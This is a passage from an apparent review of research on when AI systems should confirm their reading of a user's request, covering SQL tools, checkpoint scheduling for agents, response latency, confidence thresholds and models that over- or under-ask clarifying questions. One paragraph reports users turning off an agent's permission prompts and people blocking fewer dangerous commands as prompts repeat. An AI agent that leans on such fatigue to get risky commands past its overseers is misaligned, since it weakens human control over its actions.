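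Thirty university students tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP, with eight tasks and ten minutes for each tool. Half of them had never used SQL. Of the tasks the students completed, they got 85% right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. If skipped and unreached tasks count as wrong, the figures are about 70%, 43% and 20%.

SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of the assigned tasks, which gives a rough single-pass baseline. Tian and colleagues report an improvement from 48% to 85%, but the 85% excludes tasks that people didn't finish. An improvement to about 70% is a fairer estimate.

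These results are almost the same as those for STEPS, which had no such links, so the new aids may have done little for accuracy. A smaller study with eight people also suggests little effect on accuracy. With plain text steps, they completed an average of 4.9 of eight tasks and got 81.6% of those right. With the links and intermediate results, they completed 6.4 and got 84.3% right. The main benefits seem to have been speed and confidence. One participant complained of having to scroll constantly to find the data without the links.

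Even someone who knows the tool well can miss a mismatch between a step and the stored data. In *SQLucid*, the first author worked through 100 tasks, and one query failed because it looked for the citizenship "French" where the database had "France". Either word looks right in a written step. In the medical database that Qiu and colleagues studied, 22.5% of questions contained at least one value written differently from the stored one, often because of an abbreviation or a misspelling. A display that shows the matching stored value as well as the column would make such errors easier to find.

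Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models highlighted the key facts in a question and used the same colours for those facts in the answer. The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise correct answers. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to persuade people that it was right.

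This may be because a link shows which words the system used, but not whether it interpreted them correctly. If "best" and "order total" share a colour, the manager may take that as evidence that order total is the right measure. Similarly, highlighting part of a picture shows which part the model used, but not what it detected there.

### Pseudo-code and diagrams

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of displaying solutions to school mathematics problems. Each of the 125 students saw ten solutions in one format and had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

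| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive forms than with ordinary text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. No two formats differed significantly in the time people took. The interactive forms shared several features, including a summary of the problem beside the solution and a separate colour for each variable. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram itself helped or whether any tidy layout with a summary would have done as well.

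Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The share of wrong steps identified is better evidence, because a student couldn't identify the wrong step just by assuming there was one. The study provides little evidence about false corrections, since each student saw only one correct solution.

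These students also judged complete solutions rather than confirming an interpretation, and no system used their verdicts to produce a new answer. The result suggests that layout can raise the detection rate, but the study didn't measure the repair rate or the accuracy of the whole exchange. As in Ning and colleagues' study, the students knew to look for mistakes, which probably raised their scores.

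A study of AI agents helps clarify which mistakes a diagram exposes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to decide whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. In some sessions, participants saw an ordinary chat display with the request, a progress checklist and the output. In others, they also saw a workflow diagram that a tool called Trace2Flow made from the record of the agent's actions. They could open each box in the diagram to inspect its inputs and outputs.

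| Mistake | Correct judgements with chat only | Correct judgements with chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent failed to filter out customer reviews it had already recorded | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
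| Total | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The overall difference was statistically significant, although the numbers for each mistake are very small. The diagram seems to have helped most when the mistake changed the diagram's shape. One participant noticed the missing sheet because the diagram had only two branches: "There should be a third branch." The diagram helped less with the fictional place, because it included the step that checked the candidate's location and only the content of that step was wrong. Similarly, a diagram might show the manager that the calculation leaves out refunds, but not that the dates are wrong, because the box containing them would look normal.

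However, people will notice a missing branch only if they expect it to be there. Wu and colleagues gave their participants a workplace scenario that set out what the task required, but the manager would have to think of refunds herself. Diagrams can also be hard to read. In Ning and colleagues' study of faulty SQL queries, a diagram brought no significant improvement over editing the query directly.

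As with the mathematics solutions, participants reviewed finished work, so the study provides evidence about detecting mistakes rather than confirming an interpretation in advance. Every case contained a mistake, so the study can't show how often a diagram leads people to reject correct work.

Participants did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request. With the diagram available, they judged 11 of 13 cases correctly when they did this, but only four of eight when they looked at both the diagram and the output without comparing them. The two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. This is a reason to keep the original request on screen beside any display of the interpretation, though the people who compared sources may already have been more careful.

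## What does confirmation cost in time and effort?

When the sales manager checks the steps of her query before it runs, the process takes more than the few seconds she spends reading. The system first has to write the steps. If she has turned to something else in the meantime, it has to wait for her to come back. She reads the steps, decides whether they match what she meant, and may need to type a correction. Afterwards it can take her a moment to get back to her other work.

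Writing the interpretation takes computing time, and reading it takes the person's attention. If the person is away, the answer is delayed even though neither is being used. A measurement can easily leave out the person's time and attention. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for models that ask questions before answering, measures resource use mainly in tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes. By that measure, a short question that takes a minute to think about counts as less than a long one that a person can answer at a glance.

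### Waiting for the interpretation

*IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for the system's delay and the person's input. The system lets someone command a robot with a phrase such as "Bring me that" and a glance or pointing gesture. GPT-4o turns this into nine possible instructions, and a headset displays them three at a time. The person selects one by looking at it and pressing a button on a ring.

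In Liu and colleagues' test with 12 people in a virtual home, giving a command took about 5 seconds on average, or about 2 seconds for simple tasks. The model then took about 15 seconds to generate the nine instructions, and the whole exchange took more than 20 seconds. Not all of that wait is due to confirmation, because a robot that acted immediately would also have to work out what the person meant. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without the confirmation step, so we don't know how much delay it added. A faster model would shorten the delay.

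Fifteen seconds is a long delay for an interface. By the usual design standards, a delay of about 1 second interrupts a train of thought, and attention drifts after about 10. But people may be more patient with language models. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used an assistant for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The delay made little difference to how people used the assistant, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Participants often took a delay as a sign of deliberation, although long waits frustrated some of them or made them doubt the system's reliability.

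Delays seem to matter more in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made people feel less engaged, rate the agent as less competent and become less willing to talk to it again. Of 54 participants, 22 gave slowness as a reason for choosing their least favourite agent. The difference from Tan and colleagues' results may partly arise because these participants could compare faster and slower agents, whereas each person in Tan and colleagues' study experienced only one delay.

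Neither study tested confirmation, which makes the person wait twice, once for the interpretation and again for the answer. Someone willing to wait 20 seconds for a finished letter might resend the request or give up after waiting 20 seconds for a question about the letter.

### The person's turn

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed 48 people as they supervised a simulated AI agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 247 seconds on average, of which people spent 32 seconds (13%) confirming that the work was right and 22 seconds (9%) finding the step that had gone wrong. The agent's execution took the other 78%. These averages combine tasks with checkpoints along the way and tasks with one check at the end. Participants checked the agent's actions, not its interpretation of a request, so the figures are only a rough guide to how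 long it takes to confirm an interpretation.

Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. The time it takes to read an interpretation probably also depends on how much of it is new. For example, a manager who has already approved the dates will need less time if the system shows her only the part about refunds.

People also spend time watching for mistakes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a web agent that users can interrupt. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and people intervened for 23.9 seconds. On tasks that people chose freely, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. But users had to watch the agent continuously to know when to step in, so the intervention times understate the attention they gave it. Users gave a neutral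 rating, on average, when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without CowPilot.

Implicit confirmation saves the person a reply, but it also takes effort that is easy to overlook, because she has to be paying attention at the right moment to object. In preliminary interviews by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said they were unsure when to check, even when they could take control at any time. One would "rather do it myself" than check every step.

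None of these studies measured how long a system waits for someone who has walked away, because the participants stayed at their screens. In ordinary use, this wait could be the longest delay. If a research tool asks its question just after the user leaves for lunch, a reply that takes eight seconds to give can delay the report by an hour.

There is little direct evidence on how disruptive the interruption itself is. In Zhou and colleagues' main study, 77% of participants disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow. However, they had no other work to interrupt, and six of their seven tasks contained an error, so they had good reason to find the checkpoints useful.

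### When does one check save time?

A check takes time on every request but saves time only when it catches a mistake. The rule below is a simple calculation with invented values, not a finding from any of these studies.

Let *c* be the time that one check takes, and *W* the work that an early correction avoids. As before, *q* is the chance that the interpretation is right and *d* is the detection rate. The check saves (1 − *q*)*dW* on average, so it saves time overall if

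*c* < (1 − *q*)*dW*.

Suppose a check takes 8 seconds, the person notices 70% of wrong interpretations, and missing one means redoing the whole task.

| Length of task (*W*) | Chance that the interpretation is right (*q*) | Average time saved by catching mistakes | Net effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.80 | 8.4 seconds | Saves 0.4 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 0.95 | 2.1 seconds | Costs 5.9 seconds |
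| 20 minutes | 0.95 | 42 seconds | Saves 34 seconds |

The check breaks even when *q* is about 0.81 for the one-minute task and about 0.99 for the 20-minute task. The system's delay can matter as much as the person's. If the person has to wait an extra 15 seconds for the interpretation to appear, *c* rises to 23 seconds, and checking the one-minute task saves time only if the system misunderstands more than half of all requests.

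The rule is generous to confirmation because it assumes that people fix every mistake they notice and never spoil a right interpretation. With the repair rate *r* and false correction rate *f* from the error model, and assuming that a spoiled interpretation wastes as much work as any other wrong one, the average saving becomes

[(1 − *q*)*dr* − *qf*]*W*.

If *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.02, the check now adds about 2 seconds overall to the one-minute task at *q* = 0.80. The net saving on the 20-minute task falls from 34 seconds to about 3.

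The result also depends on whose time counts, and *c* and *W* must measure the same kind of time. If the manager waits at her desk while a 20-minute task runs, a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes of her time. If she works on something else, it may waste only the two minutes she needs to notice the problem and explain the task again. *W* is then 120 seconds, and at *q* = 0.95 the check saves 4.2 seconds of her attention on average but takes 8.

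She might care more about when the answer arrives. If she takes five minutes to return to the question, the check delays the task by about 308 seconds. At *q* = 0.95, the check then gets her the correct answer sooner, on average, only if the task runs for more than about two and a half hours. These estimates leave out the harm a mistake can do. Preventing that harm may justify a check that loses time, as when a few seconds of checking avoids a payment to the wrong person.

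### Effort in the robot study

Zhang and colleagues asked how much effort confirmation takes, rather than how much time. Each of their 32 participants worked with one of four versions of a robot called Tiago, eight people per version. Two versions stated their interpretation of a request and waited for a reply, while the other two acted immediately. In each pair, one version interpreted requests correctly and the other misinterpreted them in plausible ways, such as treating "Can you…?" as a question about the robot's abilities.

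Each participant did two tasks, both simulated with props. The low-stakes task was stocking grocery store shelves, and the high-stakes task was preparing an injection for a critically ill patient while a timer counted down from ten minutes. A second robot also gave Tiago scripted, indirect requests so that every participant saw how Tiago handled them. After each task, participants rated their communication effort on a five-point scale.

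Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of people giving a higher effort rating were about 3.3 times as great when the robot Tiago asked for confirmation, and about 50 times as great when it misunderstood them. When the stakes were high, the estimate for asking was slightly lower, at about 2.6 times. Asking for confirmation didn't significantly improve people's sense that they and the robot understood each other.

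Given the standard error for misunderstandings, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to about 1,200. The reported standard error for explicit responses is about 800 times smaller, which is implausible with only 32 people and suggests a problem in fitting the model. The very low p-values for explicit responses and for stakes are therefore weak evidence.

If the statistical model uses the standard coding, the figure of 3.3 applies only to requests that Tiago understood. When Tiago misunderstood, the estimates suggest that asking first greatly reduced people's effort, which would make sense if it saved them from undoing a wrong action. But the interaction between asking first and misunderstanding was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

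In interviews, several people whose robot always understood them said its questions were tiresome, especially in the grocery task. One "just wanted to press a skip button" at times and wanted confirmation only when a misunderstanding was likely. Another began giving very precise instructions so that the robot would have no reason to ask, putting effort into wording requests instead of answering questions.

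Participants valued confirmation more in the medical task. One participant praised the robot's caution even though it kept misunderstanding, explaining that "if you work in a hospital, you need that kind of precision". Another, whose robot acted correctly without asking, would have liked it to confirm before mixing the test tube. A third, whose robot never asked and often misunderstood, checked its understanding by first asking whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was. Some also found that hearing a vague request restated precisely helped them clarify what they wanted.

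The participants were aged 18 to 38 and came mostly from a university community. Six said the stakes did not affect how they felt because they knew the tasks were simulations. Each robot was consistently right or consistently wrong in its interpretations, so the study can't show how people respond to a system that is right nine times out of ten. The versions that asked for confirmation also described objects more precisely, while the others repeated the participant's own words. Some of the extra effort may have come from that difference in wording.

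### When the questions keep coming

A few well-chosen questions don't seem to annoy people much. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 90 people answered two clarifying questions before each of three recommendations, such as which car to buy or how to arrange a group dinner. On average, they rated the extra effort at only 2.8 out of 7, and the usefulness of the first question at 7.7 out of 10 and the second at 8.0. They were also slightly more satisfied with the assistant than the 90 people who were asked no questions.

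The questions also saved some work later. People who answered them asked for a change to suit their personal preferences after 11% of the recommendations, compared with 19% in the group without questions. They also reviewed the recommendations less closely, which is a drawback. But these were unusually good questions. For each topic, the researchers had a model draft three and chose the one they thought most likely to affect the recommendation. Each question offered just two options and explained their advantages and disadvantages.

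*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists several ways in which models ask unnecessary questions when left to themselves. Some correctly infer what the user wants but still ask "is this what you mean?" Some keep dividing a point into finer distinctions after the user has settled it, or reopen it later in different words. Others ask whether the user wants a sum, an average or a count when the request already implies one, or question the choice of chart instead of asking for the information they lack. In the time calculation, a redundant question has a *q* close to 1, so almost any time spent on it is too much.

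Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that bypasses permission requests or told the system to stop prompting them about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode, though some users may choose it because they want the agent to run unattended, not because the prompts annoy them. Repetition also appears to make people less careful. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

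If the same thing happens with interpretations, each question lowers *d* for later ones, so a check that would save time if it were the only one may waste time if it is the fiftieth. But these prompts asked for permission to act, and people may pay more attention to a statement of what they asked for. As noted earlier, users reject plans far more often than permission requests. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

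None of these studies measured how many people stopped using a service because it kept asking them to confirm its interpretation. Paid participants have a reason to finish, so experiments may understate how often ordinary users would give up. The Claude Code figures come from ordinary use, but they measure people switching off the questions rather than abandoning the product.

### Who bears the cost

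Experts probably gain less from routine confirmation than novices. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which robot instructions written for novices were redundant for experts and made communication less efficient. They also cite work in which users expected a robot to drop its confirmations as they became familiar with it. A confirmation question may be more useful to a novice because it can reveal a choice she did not know she had to make, while an expert who has already specified that choice only rereads it.

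People who rely on voice can't skim an interpretation, whereas someone reading it on a screen can go straight to the doubtful part. A 40-word interpretation takes about 16 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute. With *c* at 16 seconds, the check on the one-minute task would break even at a *q* of about 0.62 instead of 0.81. A spoken system can save time by confirming only the uncertain item or letting the user interrupt as soon as she hears a mistake.

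Checking an interpretation and recovering from a wrong one can both take more time and effort for blind people. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind users get technical support, described having to carry out each suggested step, interpret the result through a screen reader and often undo the step. They found unstructured text hard to process, and one said lists help because a screen reader can jump between items. A blind user may therefore check an interpretation faster when it is a short list than when the same content is in a paragraph.

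When an agent doesn't ask, blind users can lose a choice as well as time. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four blind or low-vision people who tried a web agent for a week. Tasks took them 42 seconds on average with the agent, compared with 217 seconds using a screen reader alone. But the agent often chose for them. When one person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the others. In 95% of the ambiguous cases the researchers discussed with them, participants had not realised there was more than one valid option. Someone who can see the page might notice the other flavours without being asked.

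Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it finds such a choice. It plays a distinctive tone and presents the options in a form with headings that a screen reader can navigate. In a test on 256 tasks, it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, but about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. Each of those pauses gives the user a form to work through by ear. Even so, when ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae, their choices matched their preferences better than with two other agents.

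People can confirm an interpretation without typing or speaking. IntenBot's users could select an instruction by looking at it and pressing a ring button with their thumb, and they could give simple commands without words. Wordless commands were easy to learn but less accurate at the first attempt, so people had to repeat them more often. IntenBot was not tested with people who have a motor or speech impairment, who might find the eye tracking and ring button difficult to use.

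## When should a system ask, and when should it go ahead?

A designer who wants to avoid both needless questions and costly mistakes needs a rule for choosing which requests to check.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed an influential rule for interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the lead. He tested the rule in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help users schedule meetings.

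### Weighing a question against a wrong guess

Suppose a user receives an email asking, "Can we talk on Thursday at three?" The assistant estimates *p*, the probability that she wants an appointment in her calendar. It can open a filled-in appointment, ask her whether she wants one, or do nothing. Each choice has one value if she wants the appointment and another if she doesn't. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

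| Choice | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of its two values, weighted by their probabilities. For opening the appointment, it is *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2. The assistant makes the choice with the highest expected utility. With these values, it should do nothing if *p* is below 0.38, ask if *p* is between 0.38 and 0.71, and open the appointment if *p* is higher. If acting wrongly did more harm, for example by sending an invitation to a client, its value might fall from 0.2 to 0, which would raise the upper threshold from 0.71 to 0.78.

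An assistant that has received a direct request can't sensibly do nothing, so it only has to choose between asking and going ahead. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong interpretation and *c* the cost of asking. If the person's reply always settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a wrong guess costs ten times as much as a question, the threshold is 0.90.

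Real people miss some mistakes and introduce others, which makes a question less valuable. With the detection, repair and false correction rates from the error model, the condition has the same form as the earlier time calculation, and the threshold becomes

*p* < (*dr* − *c*/*L*) / (*dr* + *f*).

With the earlier invented rates (*d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.02), the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.76. A system designed for a perfect user would therefore ask real people about many requests (those with *p* between 0.76 and 0.90) where asking does more harm than good.

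### A fixed threshold in practice

*Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo et al., 2026) describes a simple modern version of the rule. Its system, ConverseMR, runs on a mixed-reality headset, which overlays virtual panels on the wearer's view of the room. The wearer can say "Anchor the control panel to my head", and a language model turns this into instructions for placing the panel. The model also rates its confidence in its interpretation.

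If the rating is above 80%, the system uses implicit confirmation: it moves the panel, reports in speech and text what it understood, and lets the wearer undo the change. If the rating is lower, or the command has several possible meanings, the system asks a question first. Under the simple version of Horvitz's rule, an 80% threshold makes sense if a wrong move is five times as bad for the wearer as being asked a question.

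In a study with 24 people, ConverseMR acted on 89.6% of 988 spoken commands without asking and requested clarification for the other 10.4%. After the 781 commands that led to a definite change, people replaced their request 32.4% of the time, made a further adjustment 31.2% of the time, and moved on to a different panel only 27.7% of the time.

These follow-ups don't mean that the system misunderstood most commands. One participant asked for a panel to be anchored to their torso, found this impractical and moved it to their head. Asking them to confirm the first command wouldn't have helped, because they did mean the torso. When an action is quick and easy to reverse, seeing the result can be more informative than answering a question about it.

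Elahimanesh and colleagues didn't compare the 80% threshold with any other, so the study doesn't show that it is the right one. Participants gave ConverseMR a median rating of 5 out of 7 for how correctly it carried out their commands, and they reported spending more time correcting mistakes with it than with menus and dragging.

### Why confidence has to be calibrated

A threshold works as intended only if the system's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the interpretations it rates at 80% are right. Suppose a question takes one minute and a wrong interpretation wastes five, so the threshold is 80%. If an overconfident system rates 100 requests at 90% but interprets only 70 correctly, it goes ahead with all 100, and the 30 mistakes waste 150 minutes. Asking every time would have taken 100 minutes, assuming the replies were always right. If an underconfident system rates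 100 requests at 70% but interprets 95 correctly, its questions take 100 minutes, when going ahead would have wasted only 25.

A developer can sometimes work around poor calibration by using records of past mistakes to set the threshold, as long as the confidence ratings rank requests correctly from most to least doubtful. But that threshold suits only one balance between the harm of a wrong action and the bother of an unnecessary question. A system that both moves panels and deletes files needs a much higher threshold for deleting, and working out how much higher requires probabilities that match how often its interpretations are correct.

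Calibration alone isn't enough either. A system that understands 90% of requests and gives each one a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which requests it has misunderstood and should ask about.

### Placing checks in a long task

Horvitz's rule covers a single decision. An agent that books a trip or fills a shopping basket takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put checkpoints in such a task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each. In all 40 cases, people began by checking the final result. In 35 they then looked for the cause of a problem, and in 33 they corrected a problem.

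Users usually dealt with an agent's mistake in four stages. In a hotel search, for example, the agent's log might read "click July 4th" while the screenshot shows 9 July selected. The user sees that the result is wrong (confirmation), checks each step from the start until she finds the bad click (diagnosis), tells the agent the right date (correction), and waits while it repeats everything from that step onwards (redoing).

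Checking more often means more confirmations, but each mistake then takes less time to find and spoils fewer steps. To find the best balance, let *C* be the time for one confirmation, *D* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *K* the time to explain a correction, and *R* the time to redo one step. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

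T(*i*, *j*) = *C* + P(steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right) × V(*j*) + Σ<sub>m</sub> P(first mistake is at step *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + V(*m* − 1)],

where *m* runs from *i* + 1 to *j*. V(*i*) is the expected time if the system chooses the best next checkpoint, so it is the smallest value of T(*i*, *j*) over all possible *j*. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to run each step for the first time, which is the same for every schedule.

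*V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the solution starts at the end of the task, where there is only one choice. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out *K* because every mistake needs correcting no matter when the person finds it, so *K* doesn't affect the best schedule.

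Once the person has verified step 4, the only remaining check comes after step 5 and takes one unit of time. Step 5 has a 15% chance of being wrong. If it is, finding the mistake takes one unit, redoing the step takes another, and the same expected time is added again because the new attempt may also fail. The expected remaining time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53 units. The system can then use this value to compare the two choices after step 3, and work back to the start in the same way.

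| Last verified step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | 7.51 | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | – | – | 3.67 | 3.52 | 3.22 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 2.96 | 2.39 |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | 1.53 |

The lowest figure in the top row is for a check after step 2, and the lowest in the row for step 2 is for a check after step 5. The best plan is therefore to check after step 2, when the two least reliable steps are done, and again at the end, for an expected 7.51 units. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68. The plan can change depending on what a check finds. If the first check shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next should come after step 3.

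The formula assumes that people notice every mistake at a checkpoint and never reject correct work. In the 40 cases that Zhou and colleagues watched, people missed a mistake five times. A missed mistake would do extra harm under this scheme, because the system treats everything before a passed checkpoint as correct and would later send the person to look for the problem in the wrong place.

### How much time the schedule saved

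Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules in the study of 48 people described earlier. The simulated agent took 8 steps to fill a shopping basket, 12 to edit an image and 16 to play the cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the scheduled checkpoints. The mistake was in the same part of the task both times.

Tasks took an average of 264.70 seconds with a check only at the end and 228.86 seconds with the scheduled checkpoints, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. The checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they made tasks 4.5% longer, because people had spent time confirming correct steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checkpoints.

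The experiment measured time, not whether people's results were more accurate. It also fixed the agent's speed and success rates in advance, so the schedule relied on rates that a real system would have to estimate.

All the tasks in the time comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues used to plan the checkpoints, about a third of tasks would contain no mistakes, and checkpoints can only slow those tasks down. If checkpoints slowed them about as much as they slowed tasks with late mistakes, the average time saving would be closer to 8%.

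Simulations by Zhou and colleagues suggest that choosing a sensible number of checks matters more than choosing exactly where to put them. In 5,000 simulated runs of each schedule, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best randomly placed one, which used the same number of checks. But every step in those simulations was equally reliable. When the researchers made steps 6 to 9 of a 16-step task less reliable than the rest, the calculated schedule put more checks among them.

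### What changes as agents become more reliable

Zhou and colleagues set the success rate at between 87.5% and 93% per step, so the agent completes only about a third of tasks without a mistake. Newer agents do better. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. If each task took 16 steps, that would be about 98% per step.

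The more reliable a system is, the fewer checks it needs. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the success rate per step was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

That doesn't mean checkpoints will disappear, because agents are also taking on longer tasks. A rough approximation shows how the two trends interact. If each step fails with a small probability *e*, and the system checks every *s* steps, confirmation takes *C*/*s* per step. A mistake is on average about halfway between two checks, so finding and redoing it takes about *s*(*D* + *R*)/2. The total is lowest when

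*s* ≈ √(2*C* / (*e*(*D* + *R*))).

In the simulated task, a confirmation took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 and redoing one took 10. With these times, the best interval between confirmations is about 4 steps at 91% reliability, 12 at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. Cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth only roughly triples the interval. At 99% reliability, a 16-step task needs just the final confirmation, but a 100-step task needs about eight.

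The calculation counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could have mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. People may misjudge when checks are needed. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and needed few checks, although agents often got it wrong.

The formula also assumes that the agent has understood the request. A developer could treat the interpretation as the first step. If it is wrong, everything that follows may have to be redone, so checking it can save the most time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give some idea of how much a clear request helps. When they rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%. They took the missing details from the program that scores the tasks, so a real user's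 clarifications might help less.

A single confirmation at the start can't replace every later question, because some questions only come up once the work has started. For example, "the shirt I bought last week" may seem clear until an agent finds several shirts in the order history. In another experiment, GPT-5 could retry a failed task up to five times. It succeeded in 64.5% of cases when the only feedback was that it had failed, and in 73.0% when a simulated user explained what was missing.

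### Models that recognise ambiguity but answer anyway

These rules assume that a system will ask when it has good reason to, but language models often don't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of *Annie*. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

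Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated supporting text as a sign that the question was answerable. If so, a system that searches before it answers may be less likely to check what the person meant, even when it has found material on several possible meanings.

Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so the number of ambiguous questions they identified is a poor measure of their ability to recognise ambiguity. A model that called every question ambiguous would have identified all 575. GPT-4 instead missed most of the ambiguous questions, identifying only 15% to 27% of them, though it was right about roughly 90% of the clear ones. If models asked for clarification based on these judgements, they would therefore ask many unnecessary questions as well as some useful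 ones.

All ten models were old by the time the study appeared, and the newest was GPT-4.1. More recent models ask more often, at least when working as agents.

### Newer models ask, but often about the wrong things

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as web-browsing agents on 74 tasks. Some involved finding information, and others involved actions such as ordering food or booking a stay. GPT-5.6-terra simulated the user. It had the full instructions and a profile, such as a retired person on a modest income. It wrote the request as that person might, often leaving things out, and answered the agent's questions.

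| Model | Asked at least once on information tasks | Asked at least once on action tasks | Questions asked | Share about something the user had left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

The models asked more questions on action tasks, even though users left out more requirements on information tasks. Across all nine models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

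Some of the questions about stated requirements were useful. When users had asked to review an action before it went ahead, the models asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, as the users wanted. These confirmations don't count towards the 24%.

Li and colleagues compared models' attempts at the same task with and without asking a question. Four models did better when they asked, and five did worse. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse and Claude Opus 5.5 slightly better. The comparison can't show whether asking caused these differences, because the models chose when to ask and asked more often on harder tasks.

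In a second experiment, Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting and kept the users' opening requests the same. Its average score on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks where the agent received the full original instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of these tasks went from success to failure, and only one went from failure to success.

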